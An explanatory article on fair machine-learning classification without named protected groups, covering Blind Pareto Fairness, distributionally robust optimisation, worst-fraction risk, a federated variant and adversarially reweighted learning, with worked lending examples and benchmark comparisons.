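# Pareto-efficient fair classification without named protected groups: assumptions, guarantees and disputes

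## Group risk, Pareto efficiency and unknown groups

Fair classification is a field of machine learning that studies how a model's errors fall on different groups of people, and how to train models whose errors fall less heavily on some of them. Most methods start from a list of protected groups, usually defined by race, sex or age, and need to know who belongs to which group, at least during training. A smaller family of methods works without the list. The best known of these that also aims at Pareto efficiency (a state in which no one can gain unless someone else loses) is Blind Pareto Fairness (BPF), which Martinez, Bertran and colleagues introduced in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (2021). BPF aims to train a classifier that does as well as possible for the worst-off group of at least a chosen size, whoever its members are, and that leaves no one else worse off than that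 goal requires.

High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group, which is the problem all these methods address. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) imagine a hospital whose algorithm correctly diagnoses 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients. If nine patients in ten are Blue, the algorithm is right 86% of the time, even though Red patients might do as well with a coin toss.

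### Loss, risk and ordinary training

A classifier takes the information about a case, its features X, and assigns a probability to each possible value of the label Y. For a lender, the features might be the answers on an application form and the label whether the applicant repays. A loss scores one prediction against the true label, and lower is better. Three losses recur in this literature:

- Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
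- The Brier score takes the difference between the predicted probability and the truth for each label (1 for the label that occurred, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the squares.
- Zero-one loss ignores the probabilities and counts only the decision: 1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is right. Its average is the error rate.

Suppose the classifier gives an applicant a probability of 0.8 of repaying, and the lender therefore grants the loan. If the applicant repays, the cross-entropy is 0.22, the Brier score is 0.08 and the zero-one loss is 0. If the applicant defaults, the losses are 1.61, 1.28 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a classifier that gave the true label a probability of only 0.01 would have a cross-entropy of 4.61, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 2. A uniform classifier gives every label the same probability for every person, so its loss is the same whichever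 label is true. With two labels, that loss is 0.69 in cross-entropy and 0.5 in Brier score.

The risk of a group is its average loss. If A stands for group membership, h for the classifier and ℓ for the loss, the risk of group a is

r_a(h) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | A = a ].

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss over all the data. When the groups divide up the population, that average is the sum of the group risks, each weighted by the group's share of the population. A group that makes up 2% of the population therefore has a weight of 2%.

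### Four classifiers and two groups

Two thirds of a lender's applicants are Blue, and 90% of them repay. The other third are Red, and 60% of them repay. The application form does not record the group, and everyone's answers look alike, so the lender can only assign every applicant the same probability of repayment. The table gives Brier risks for four choices of this probability.

| Probability of repayment given to everyone | Risk of Blue | Risk of Red | Average risk | What it is |
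|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.34 | Pareto-efficient; best for Blue |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.32 | Pareto-efficient; the result of ordinary training |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 | Pareto-efficient; minimax |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal risks; worse for both groups than 0.6 |

One classifier dominates another if no group has a higher risk under it and at least one group has a lower risk. A classifier is Pareto-efficient if no available classifier dominates it. The first three rows are Pareto-efficient because moving from any of them to another lowers one group's risk and raises the other's. The last row is not, because the lender could lower both groups' risk by switching from 0.5 to 0.6.

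Pareto efficiency alone is a weak requirement. Ordinary training already satisfies it, since a classifier that was better for one group and no worse for the other would also have a lower average risk. The choice of 0.9 also satisfies it, yet leaves Red applicants with the highest risk in the table.

A minimax classifier makes the largest group risk as small as possible. Here it predicts a probability of 0.6, because no single probability can bring Red's risk below 0.48. Minimax alone is not enough either, because it can leave another group's risk higher than necessary. Suppose the lender had a better form, on which some answers occurred only among Blue applicants. The lender could predict poorly for those applicants without changing Red's risk, and the classifier would still be minimax as long as Blue's risk stayed under 0.48. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020)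 closed this gap for named groups, which are specified in advance by an attribute such as race or sex, by choosing the classifier with the smallest maximum risk among the efficient ones. BPF applies both requirements to groups without names.

The result in the equal-risk row holds in general. When all groups have the same risk, that shared value is also the maximum risk. A minimax classifier's maximum risk is by definition no higher, so every group does at least as well under minimax. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) concludes that one way to compute the best equal-risk model is to find a minimax model and then deliberately increase the error of every group that is doing better than the worst. *Leveling down in computer vision* reports that many fairness heuristics used in that field degraded performance even for the most disadvantaged groups.

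Equality and efficiency do not always conflict. If only 40% of Red applicants repaid, the choice of 0.5 would lie between the two groups' repayment rates and would be efficient, minimax and equal. Liang and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a general test. They call the features group-balanced if each group, under the classifier that suits it best, has a lower error than the other group, and group-skewed otherwise. The lender's form in the table is group-skewed, since even the classifier that suits Red best leaves Red with a risk of 0.48 against Blue's 0.36. Someone who values a smaller gap for its own sake could then defend the move from 0.6 to 0.5. In the published version of the paper, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) state that lowering both groups' accuracy for the sake of fairness is justified if and only if the features are group-skewed. The theorem does not settle the moral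 question of whether anyone ought to value a smaller gap in that way.

### Why group risks conflict

It is not obvious that a lender should have to choose between Blue and Red at all. The reason lies in a formula from *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, where Martinez and colleagues split a group's risk into two parts. For the Brier score, one part is the noise that would remain even if the group had a classifier of its own. The other is the average squared distance between p(Y|X,A), the true probabilities for that group given the features, and the probabilities that the shared classifier assigns. Cross-entropy splits in the same way, with a different measure of distance. If q is the probability that the lender gives to everyone, then

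risk of Blue = 0.18 + 2(q − 0.9)²

risk of Red = 0.48 + 2(q − 0.6)².

Only the squared terms depend on the lender's choice. One is smallest at q = 0.9 and the other at q = 0.6, and every value from 0.6 to 0.9 is efficient. Each of these values minimises a weighted sum of the two groups' risks. Ordinary training weights the groups by size, two thirds to one third, which gives 0.8, while putting all the weight on Red gives 0.6. Martinez and colleagues prove that every efficient classifier minimises some such weighted sum under convexity conditions (roughly, that blending two available classifiers yields another available one, whose risk is no higher than the same blend of their risks).

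The conflict between groups disappears when the label depends on the features in the same way in every group. For example, the lender's form might have one informative question. Applicants who answer yes repay 90% of the time and those who answer no repay 60% of the time, whichever group they belong to, but 80% of Blue applicants answer yes, compared with only 20% of Red applicants. The classifier that assigns 0.9 to a yes and 0.6 to a no is the best possible for both groups. The label is independent of the group given the features, and the set of efficient trade-offs is a single point.

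The risks still differ, at 0.24 for Blue and 0.42 for Red, because more Red applicants fall in the category that is harder to predict. Such a gap is not evidence that the classifier neglects anyone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the common practice of comparing a model's performance by group, arguing that a model that is optimal for every group will usually show unequal performance simply because the groups' data differ. This argument assumes that the data represent the population properly. If selection or measurement has distorted the data, a model that predicts well on the data can still make wrong predictions about the people.

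The agreement also requires a model flexible enough to use the features. If the lender's software could only assign everybody the same number, the best number would be 0.84 for Blue and 0.66 for Red, and the groups would conflict again even though the link between answers and repayment is identical in both. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* for cases where the link between features and outcome does differ between groups. If the features reveal group membership and the model is flexible enough to treat the groups separately, ordinary training already gives each group its best classifier and is therefore minimax. They tested how far this depends on flexibility by training decision trees of different depths on real datasets that included the group among the features. For trees of depth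 8 and depth 4, they could rule out a difference of a percentage point or more between ordinary and minimax training in the accuracy of the worst-off group. For trees of depth 2 they could not, which fits the theory but is weaker evidence than finding a difference.

Group risks conflict when people with the same features but from different groups have different chances of a given label, or when the model is too limited to capture the differences that the features do show. Credit is a plausible case of both. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a single linear model that has to serve two groups whose outcomes follow different linear rules, and cites evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. The paper also considers estimation error, which the lender's table leaves out. A designer has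 to estimate the true probabilities from a sample, and the error can raise one group's risk while lowering the other's. A lender may therefore aim for one efficient compromise and end up nearer to another, which weights the groups differently than it intended.

### Groups that nobody has named

All of this assumes that someone has said who is Blue and who is Red. There are three reasons to try to do without these labels. First, often nobody has recorded the attribute. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity for about 6% of its members in the United States, all of them volunteers. Second, the law sometimes restricts the attribute's collection or use, as in American lending. Third, the listed groups may not be the ones that turn out to matter. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*,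 Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that skin type can be a more useful category than race for software that analyses faces, and that dialect may be the relevant category for toxic language filters. Martinez and colleagues put this third reason first in the BPF paper, arguing that a method that fixes its groups in advance cannot anticipate who will be at risk later.

The last reason is harder to address than the other two. If the groups are known and only the records are missing, an institution can try to fill them in, as LinkedIn does by estimating race from surnames and places of residence. If the groups themselves are unknown, there is nothing to estimate, and the method has to consider every way of dividing the population. Martinez and colleagues point out that, on the account of conflict above, groups that differ only in their features create no conflict for a flexible model, so protecting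 them changes nothing. To add any protection, BPF has to allow group membership to depend on the label as well.

In the lender example, ordinary training gives every applicant a 0.8 probability of repaying, so the applicants with the highest loss are those who default. They make up a fifth of the population, and their risk is 1.28, more than twice that of Red. Two thirds of them are Red, compared with one third of all applicants, so the worst-off unnamed group only partly overlaps with the disadvantaged named group. Wang and colleagues warn that the "least advantaged" in a classification task may be mainly the cases that the model got wrong, and that helping them may do little for any community that is actually disadvantaged.

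There are four competing approaches. BPF protects every group above a minimum size. A second would protect only groups that a rule can describe, a third would reduce disparity only where this does not lower average performance, and a fourth would collect or estimate group membership. Their proponents disagree about how small a group a method can protect, whether training for the worst case changes a classifier's decisions at all, whether it helps real disadvantaged groups, and what Pareto efficiency guarantees.

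## Protecting every group above a minimum size

Designers cannot foresee everyone a classifier will serve badly. Martinez and colleagues point out that a model built on estimated group labels may therefore need retraining whenever a new group is identified. They instead choose only a minimum group size, ρ, and protect every group that makes up at least that share of the population. If ρ is 0.1, the guarantee covers women, night-shift workers, speakers of a common dialect and every other group of at least a tenth of the population, including groups whose members have nothing in common except that the classifier makes poor predictions about them.

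### Training against a shifted population

The idea of setting only a minimum group size goes back to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). Its motivating examples are services such as speech recognition, which make more mistakes with some accents and whose operators rarely know which accent each user has. In the paper's model, the population is a mixture of groups, and the operator cannot compute any group's risk because it doesn't know how many groups there are or how large they are. The operator can instead use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means considering populations that differ from the one in the data by a limited amount and training against the one where the risk is highest.

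The operator needs a measure of how far the population may shift. Hashimoto's group use the chi-squared divergence. If P is the distribution of the data and Q is another distribution, then

D(Q‖P) = E_P[ (q/p − 1)² ],

where q/p is the number of times more common a case is under Q than under P. All distributions whose divergence from P is at most r form the chi-squared ball of radius r. The DRO risk of a classifier is its highest average loss under any distribution in the ball.

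This risk bounds the risk of every group because each group is itself a shifted population. Suppose a group makes up a share a of the population, where a is at most one half. Any kind of case is at most 1/a times as common in the group as in the population, since the group's cases are also the population's cases. The squared term above is then at most (1/a − 1)² everywhere, so the group lies inside the ball with that radius and its risk cannot exceed the DRO risk. An operator who assumes that no group is smaller than ρ can therefore bound every group's risk without group labels by setting the radius to (1/ρ − 1)². For ρ = 0.2, the radius is 16.

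Searching through every distribution in the ball would be impractical, but the DRO risk also equals

min over c of { c + C · √E[ (ℓ − c)₊² ] },

where ℓ is the loss,₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, and C is a constant that grows as ρ shrinks. In this form the operator only has to find a threshold c. Cases with a loss below the threshold drop out entirely, and cases above it count by the square of the excess. For convex losses, a binary search over c finds the best value, with a new round of training for each candidate.

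Hashimoto and colleagues also had an argument about time. Users whom a service fails tend to leave. The next model then trains on data with fewer people like them, serves them worse and drives away more of them. In their model of this process, the expected number of users from group k in the next round is

(users from group k now) × ν(risk of group k) + b_k,

where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as risk rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

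Even a service that starts out fair can become unfair under these rules. Suppose a service must give everyone the same number, half of its users want −1 and half want 1, the loss is the squared distance, and the share of users who stay is e^(−risk). Ordinary training picks the average, 0, so both groups have a risk of 1. If one group then gains a lead equal to 1% of all users, the average moves towards it, more of its members stay, and the lead grows to 1.1% in the next round. The lead keeps growing until the service gives the larger group exactly what it wants. A simulated classification task began with 1,000 users in each of two groups and similar accuracy for both. With ordinary training, almost no users from one group were left after 500 rounds, whereas DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

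Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group whose share starts above ρ will stay above ρ if it makes up more than ρ of the newcomers and its risk stays below a limit that depends on ν. Keeping the DRO risk below that limit is enough to meet the risk condition, although they concede that operators will find this hard to verify. They connect the result to the philosopher John Rawls's argument that an arrangement that does the most for its worst-off members is stable because minorities have reason to support it. However, they call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the minority that DRO implicitly protects may differ from the groups known to have suffered historical bias.

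### The problem that BPF solves

Like distributionally robust optimization (DRO), Blind Pareto Fairness (BPF) minimizes the worst-case loss over groups above a minimum size, but it also requires Pareto efficiency. Martinez and colleagues object that DRO's objective excludes losses below the threshold, so DRO can harm the people with those losses without benefiting anyone.

A partition gives each combination of features x and label y a probability p(A = a | x, y) of belonging to group a. Membership can therefore be fractional and can depend on the label. The BPF problem is to find

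R* = min over h in H(A) of max over p(A | X, Y) of max over a of r_a(h), subject to p(A = a) ≥ ρ for every a,

where H(A) is the set of available classifiers that are Pareto-efficient for the partition. The two maxima belong to an adversary, which divides the population as unfavourably as the size limit allows and picks out the group with the highest risk. The minimum belongs to a learner, which looks for the efficient classifier that keeps this risk lowest.

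The learner moves first, but it must choose from a set that depends on a partition the adversary has not yet picked. In the published paper, Martinez and colleagues admit that the problem "seems ill-defined" for this reason. They answer that when the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex, swapping the minimum and the maximum does not change the result. The adversary can then choose its worst partition first, which fixes the set of efficient classifiers, and the learner can respond. This answer is sound as long as convexity holds. "Efficient" here means efficient for the worst partition, which need not match any division of people that a regulator would recognise.

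### From many groups to the worst-off fraction

For a fixed classifier, the worst partition is easy to find, even though the number of groups is unknown and each can have any membership. The adversary ranks all cases from highest loss to lowest, then takes cases from the top until the group contains a share ρ of the population. Adding more cases could not raise the group's average loss, because their losses would be no higher than those already included.

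How the adversary divides everyone else does not affect this group's risk, as long as every other group can also reach the minimum size. With m groups, this requires ρ to be at most 1/m. Martinez and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable worst-group risk is therefore the same with two groups, the worst-off share ρ and everyone else, as with any larger number.

The two-group problem has no solution when ρ exceeds one half, because each group must have a share of at least ρ. For ρ up to one half, the learner must minimise the average loss over the share ρ of cases with the highest loss. This average is the worst-fraction risk, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Minimising it still makes sense for ρ above one half, as a way to protect a badly served majority.

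Worst-fraction risk has a threshold form of its own,

min over c of { c + (1/ρ) · E[ (ℓ − c)₊ ] },

in which the best c is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. Unlike DRO with a chi-squared ball, it does not square the excess. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, prove that a group's risk never exceeds the worst-fraction risk, which in turn never exceeds the DRO risk for the same minimum size.

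The three can differ widely. In the lender example, Red applicants are a third of the total and have a risk of 0.56 under ordinary training. The worst third of all applicants consists of every defaulter plus some applicants who repay, and its risk is 0.80. A chi-squared ball for groups of one third has a radius of 4, which is just enough to include a population made up entirely of defaulters, so the DRO risk is 1.28. BPF therefore guards against a less extreme population than DRO at the same ρ, but a more extreme one than the Red group.

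The full solution is easiest to see when everyone has the same features. Suppose 20% of cases have label 1 (default, in the lender example) and ρ is 0.5. If the classifier gives label 1 a probability of q, the Brier loss, summed over both labels, is 2(1 − q)² for a case with label 1 and 2q² for a case with label 0.

Ordinary training predicts q = 0.2. The losses are 1.28 for label 1 and 0.08 for label 0, and the average risk is 0.32. The worst half of the population contains all the cases with label 1, which are 20% of the total, and another 30% with label 0. Its risk is 0.56. Since 40% of this half have label 1, the prediction that suits it best is 0.4, which brings its risk down to

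0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48.

At q = 0.4, cases with label 1 still have the higher loss, so the worst half is unchanged. Neither the adversary nor the learner can do better by changing its choice, so q = 0.4 is the BPF solution. No group that makes up half of the population or more can now have a risk above 0.48. For the other half, all of whom have label 0, risk rises from 0.08 to 0.32, and the average over everyone rises from 0.32 to 0.40. A smaller ρ would move the prediction closer to 0.5, and at the critical size, ρ = 0.4 in this example, the solution becomes the uniform classifier.

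### Why every case keeps some weight

Minimising the worst-fraction risk alone can leave other people's risk higher than necessary, as minimax can for named groups. Suppose half of a lender's applicants give an answer that only people who repay give. The other half are as likely to default as to repay. With ρ = 0.5, the worst-fraction risk is at least 0.5 whatever the lender does. The lender can reach 0.5 whether it gives the first half a repayment probability of 1 or 0.6, because even at 0.6 their loss would be only 0.32, too low to put them in the worst half.

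A classifier that gives the reliable applicants 0.6 is weakly Pareto-efficient because no alternative is better for every group, although one is better for the reliable applicants and equally good for the others. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* that such needless harm is a particular danger where some features determine the label with certainty, as the reliable applicants' answer does.

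BPF prevents it by requiring p(A = 1 | x, y) ≥ ε for every case, where A = 1 marks the worst group and ε is a small positive number. Every case then belongs at least slightly to the worst group, so the reliable applicants count enough to make 1 the only optimal prediction for them.

The general proof depends on the loss being strictly convex, which means that the average of two different predictions has a lower loss than the average of their losses. If two classifiers that made different predictions tied for the lowest risk in the worst group, their average would have a lower risk than either, which is impossible. So for any set of weights there is only one best classifier. A classifier that dominated it would have to do at least as well for the worst group, and no other classifier does.

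The floor also dilutes the protection. The adversary's best choice is now to give a weight of 1 to the cases with the highest loss and a weight of ε to all the others. The weights must average ρ, so the share of cases with full weight is ρ′ = (ρ − ε)/(1 − ε). The quantity that BPF minimises works out as

(ε/ρ) × average risk + (1 − ε/ρ) × worst-fraction risk at size ρ′.

If ε equals ρ, the first coefficient is 1 and the second is 0, so every case has the same weight and BPF becomes ordinary training. Martinez and colleagues set ε to 0.01 in their experiments. This gives the average risk a weight of 2% when ρ is 0.5 and 20% when ρ is 0.05, so a fixed floor weakens the protection of small groups much more than that of large ones.

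### The algorithm

BPF finds the solution by letting the adversary and the learner respond to each other over many rounds. The training data contain n cases, and case i has a weight w_i between ε and 1. The weights average ρ. The learner tries to lower, and the adversary to raise, the weighted risk

L(h, w) = (1/(nρ)) · Σ w_i ℓ(h(x_i), y_i).

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every case the weight ρ and train a classifier. Since all weights are equal, this is ordinary training.
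2. Take the adversary's gradient step. Each case has a running score, which starts at ρ. The weighted risk is linear in the weights, so its gradient for case i is the loss of that case divided by nρ. The adversary multiplies this by a step size η and adds it to the score.
3. Project the scores onto the permitted weights. The scores now average more than ρ, and some may exceed 1. The projection finds the closest set of weights that obeys the limits. It subtracts the same amount from every score, raises any result below ε to ε and lowers any result above 1 to 1. The amount is the one that makes the weights average ρ.
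4. Retrain the classifier with the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds and return the last classifier.

The table shows these steps for the one-feature example, with a step size that adds a tenth of each case's loss to its score. After ordinary training, the loss is 1.28 for cases with label 1 and 0.08 for cases with label 0, so their scores rise from 0.5 to 0.628 and 0.508. The projection subtracts 0.032 from both scores. Retraining then sets the prediction to the weighted share of cases with label 1.

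| Round | Weight of each case with label 1 | Weight of each case with label 0 | Prediction | Risk of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

In the ninth round the weight of the cases with label 1 reaches its upper limit, and nothing changes after that. The cases with label 0 share the remaining weight equally because they all have the same loss.

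Fully retraining a large model in every round would take a lot of computation, so Martinez and colleagues instead alternate each update of the adversary's weights with a single pass through the data by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The adversary's update uses only the running scores and the latest loss of each case, so the method adds little computation to ordinary training.

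### What the guarantee assumes

BPF requires a convex class of classifiers, meaning that blending any two classifiers in the class yields another in the class. The exchange of minimum and maximum and the argument that each set of weights has only one best classifier both depend on this condition. Neural networks of a fixed size do not strictly satisfy it, since the average of two such networks is usually a larger network. Martinez and colleagues nevertheless use networks with one hidden layer of 512 units in their experiments.

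The loss must be strictly convex and bounded. Strict convexity ensures Pareto efficiency, as explained above. Because the loss is bounded, a tiny weight on a case has only a tiny effect on the worst group's risk, so a small floor barely changes the original problem. The Brier score meets both conditions. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it meets them only if the classifier must give every label some minimum probability.

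The algorithm also needs a near-optimal learner. For any weights the adversary proposes, training must return a classifier whose weighted risk is at most γ times the lowest possible, for some known γ. If γ is 1.1, the final guarantee is up to 10% worse than the ideal. BPF uses a convergence result from *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017), which notes that neural network training is not guaranteed to be near-optimal but assumes that it is.

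The need for trustworthy labels is less obvious from the mathematics. A wrongly labelled case tends to have a high loss, which makes the adversary more likely to select it. If 5% of the labels are wrong and ρ is 0.1, errors could make up half of the group that the classifier prioritises. Hashimoto and colleagues raise this problem for DRO, noting that outliers can look like a minority group, and leave open whether a method can resist outliers and still protect unknown groups. Li and colleagues try to do both by comparing how individual cases would change the model and removing those that look like outliers. This may help with isolated errors, but is less likely to help when a whole group's labels are wrong in the same way, because those cases would resemble one another.

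Finally, someone has to know or choose ρ. The guarantee does not cover groups smaller than ρ, while a needlessly small ρ raises the risk of everyone outside the worst group. Martinez and colleagues suggest that a policymaker who finds it easier to judge risks than group sizes could state an acceptable trade-off and search for the smallest ρ that achieves it. Li and colleagues propose estimating ρ with a survey technique that protects privacy. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the participant flips again and answers "female" on heads and "male" on tails. If f is the true share of women, the expected share of "female" answers is ¼(1 − f) + ¾f, so f is twice that share minus one half. If 35% answer "female", the estimate is 20%. No single answer reveals much about the participant. But the survey requires naming a group, so it suits an institution that knows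 whom it wants to protect but lacks records of who belongs to the group. It cannot estimate the size of groups nobody has foreseen, which are the groups BPF was designed to protect.

### From the proof to the deployed model

The convergence result says that if P is an equal mixture of the classifiers from all T rounds, then

max over w of E_{h∼P}[ L(h, w) ] ≤ γR* + √(2nρ/T),

where R* is the lowest worst-group risk that any available classifier can achieve, given the floor ε. The proof has two parts. In each round, the learner's risk is at most γR*, because its response is within a factor γ of the best response, and the best response to any weights has a risk of at most R*. The adversary's gradient steps, for their part, have a property known as no regret: over many rounds, the average risk they produce comes close to what the best fixed weights would have produced. Even the best fixed weights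 therefore cannot raise the mixture's risk much above γR*.

The last term grows with the dataset size n because the bound uses a loose assumption about how fast the weighted risk changes with the weights. If no loss exceeds B, the same argument with a suitable step size gives B√(2/(ρT)), which does not depend on n. For the Brier score, where B is 2, reducing this term to 0.1 requires 1,600 rounds at a minimum size of 0.5 and 16,000 at a minimum size of 0.05.

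The guarantee applies to the mixture, which picks one of the T classifiers at random for each prediction. Chen and colleagues show that averaging the predictions of all T classifiers works just as well when the loss is convex. They also prove that without convexity, finding a single solution with the same guarantee is NP-hard (no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists). Martinez and colleagues instead deploy the classifier from the last round. It could be worse than the mixture, because in repeated games averages can settle down while individual moves keep cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors when each player responds to the other's past moves. The gap is probably small when all the convexity assumptions hold and each retraining is thorough, because small changes in the weights then lead to small changes in the classifier, and in the one-feature example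 the last classifier is exactly the right one. There is no such assurance for neural networks that get one pass through the data per round.

Protection in the training data may also fail to carry over to new cases. Martinez and colleagues bound the difference between the worst group's risk in the training data and its risk in the population. The bound widens as ρ shrinks, since a smaller group provides fewer cases to learn from. But it applies only to a partition fixed and known in advance. BPF's adversary chooses its partition after seeing the losses, so the worst group it finds in the training data may not be the worst in the population. A flexible model can worsen this problem by memorising the hard training cases, which lowers its losses on them but leaves similar new cases hard to classify. Martinez and colleagues warn that such overfitting can produce larger errors on new data than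 random guessing would.

### Training across separate institutions

Papadaki and colleagues, including all five BPF authors, extended the approach to federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals, for instance, might want a joint diagnostic model but be unable to exchange patient records. BPF is awkward here because its projection step needs the scores of all cases at once. The hospitals would have to tell a central server how their losses are distributed, which adds communication and may reveal something about patients.

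The threshold form of the worst-fraction risk avoids this, because it replaces the weights of individual cases with one number, c. The new method minimises

(1 − ε) × worst-fraction risk + ε × average risk.

At ε = 1 the objective is ordinary training, and at ε = 0 it protects only the worst fraction, with only weak Pareto efficiency. Values in between give everyone some weight. The symbol has a slightly different meaning in BPF, where a floor of ε puts a weight of ε/ρ on the average risk. Papadaki and colleagues treat the two objectives as equivalent when ε is close to zero. The equivalence strictly requires ε to be small compared with ρ, so it is least accurate for small groups.

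In each round, the server sends the current model and threshold to every hospital. Each hospital updates both with one or more gradient steps on its own patients and sends them back, and the server averages the results. The threshold form has a kink where the loss equals c, so the method uses a smooth approximation. Because every hospital applies the same threshold, a hospital with many badly predicted patients has more of them in the worst group. Suppose two hospitals are the same size, ρ is 0.1, and the worst-predicted tenth of all patients are at one hospital. The shared threshold selects exactly those patients, who make up a fifth of that hospital. If each hospital protected its own worst tenth instead, half of them would lose protection, and patients with lower losses at the other hospital would take their place.

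This version also narrows both gaps between BPF's proof and its use in practice. The algorithm returns the average of the models from all rounds, and the convergence proof applies to that average. A second proof covers performance on new cases without fixing the partition in advance, because the adversary chooses only the threshold. Both proofs require a convex, smooth and bounded loss and a convex set of model parameters, which excludes neural networks. The proof for new cases also assumes that each hospital takes only one gradient step per round. Taking several steps would reduce communication, but in Papadaki and colleagues' experiments it raised the worst group's risk when ρ was small.

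## Protecting only groups that can be described by a rule

The members of BPF's worst group may have nothing in common except a high loss. Critics therefore think protecting every possible group is too ambitious. They would protect only groups that a fairly simple function of the data can identify, such as "women under 30 who rent" or "low earners who repaid".

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with orange and green points on a plane. The model is given each point's position but not its colour. Ordinary training produces more errors on the green points, and those errors cluster near the bottom of the plane, among points with a positive label. A simple rule can identify that region without using colour. Random labelling errors would be scattered across the plane, so no simple rule could identify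 them.

Formally, given a family of functions that return 0 or 1, a group is computationally identifiable if some function in the family returns 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. In Lahoti and colleagues' version, the function may use the label as well as the features. A richer family makes more groups identifiable. If the family contains every function, every group is identifiable, including a group of one person.

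### A learner and a weak adversary

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the method that Lahoti and colleagues built on this idea, trains two models in alternation. The learner is an ordinary classifier, in their tests a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The adversary sees each case's features and true label and returns a number f_i between 0 and 1. The weight of case i is

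w_i = 1 + n · f_i / Σ f_j,

where n is the number of cases and the sum runs over all of them. The learner tries to lower the weighted cross-entropy, and the adversary tries to raise it. If there are four cases and the adversary returns 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for each of the others, the first gets a weight of 4 and the others get 1.33. The 1 in the formula ensures that every case counts. Dividing by the sum prevents the adversary from raising the loss just by making every weight larger.

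Multiplying out the weights shows what the learner minimises:

average risk + (Σ f_i ℓ_i) / (Σ f_i).

The second term is the risk of a group in which case i has fractional membership f_i. ARL therefore gives equal weight to the whole population and to the worst group that the adversary can represent.

The formula sets no minimum size for that group. Only the adversary's simplicity limits it, so Lahoti and colleagues chose a weak adversary. Their adversary is linear. It multiplies each feature and the label by learned coefficients, adds the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It can pick out low earners who repaid, but not a scatter of unrelated cases. They warn that a more expressive adversary may overfit to outliers, and they report that the linear one performed best on their small datasets.

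Even a linear adversary is powerful, because the label is one of its inputs. In the original lender example, everyone's answers look alike, so the adversary can distinguish people only by the label, which lets it approximate the group of defaulters arbitrarily closely. If the lender gives everyone a repayment probability of 0.8, the average cross-entropy is 0.50 and the defaulters' is 1.61, for a total of 2.11. The total is lowest, at 1.39, when the lender gives everyone 0.5. A weak adversary therefore restricts which features can define a group, but the method can still produce the uniform classifier.

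### What adversarial reweighting achieved

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three standard datasets, predicting whether someone in US census data earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a law student passes the bar exam (LSAC), and whether the police rearrest an offender within two years (COMPAS). They withheld race and sex from the models and used these attributes only to score the results by group. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The DRO column shows the version they tuned for the best overall AUC.

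| Dataset | Group scored | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Everyone | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Adult | Worst-off group | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Adult | Smallest group | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | Everyone | 0.813 | 0.709 | 0.823 |
| LSAC | Worst-off group | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC | Smallest group | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | Everyone | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.743 |
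| COMPAS | Worst-off group | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS | Smallest group | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

ARL beat DRO in every row, and on Adult and LSAC it improved on ordinary training both overall and for the worst-off group. On COMPAS the worst-off group did worse than under ordinary training, by 0.016. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as no notable difference, but it is larger than the gain of 0.014 on Adult.

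Black women, the smallest group in Adult, had the largest gain, and most of it probably came from rebalancing the labels. Only 23% of the people in Adult have the higher income, and ARL gave high weights to all of them, including those the learner already classified correctly. Lahoti and colleagues also tried weighting each case by the rarity of its race and sex, which raised the AUC for Black women only from 0.875 to 0.883. Weighting by the rarity of race, sex and label together raised it to 0.932. ARL with an adversary that saw race and sex but not the label reached 0.879.

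ARL can help a named group only if the features and label partly predict who belongs to it. To check this, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race from the features and label. It was right 90% of the time on Adult, 94% on LSAC and 61% on COMPAS, and they offer the low COMPAS figure as an explanation for ARL's poor result on that dataset. The Adult figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Martinez and colleagues report that the dataset is 85.6% White and 9.6% Black. If the model only had to tell those two groups apart, always guessing "White" would also be right about 90% of the time.

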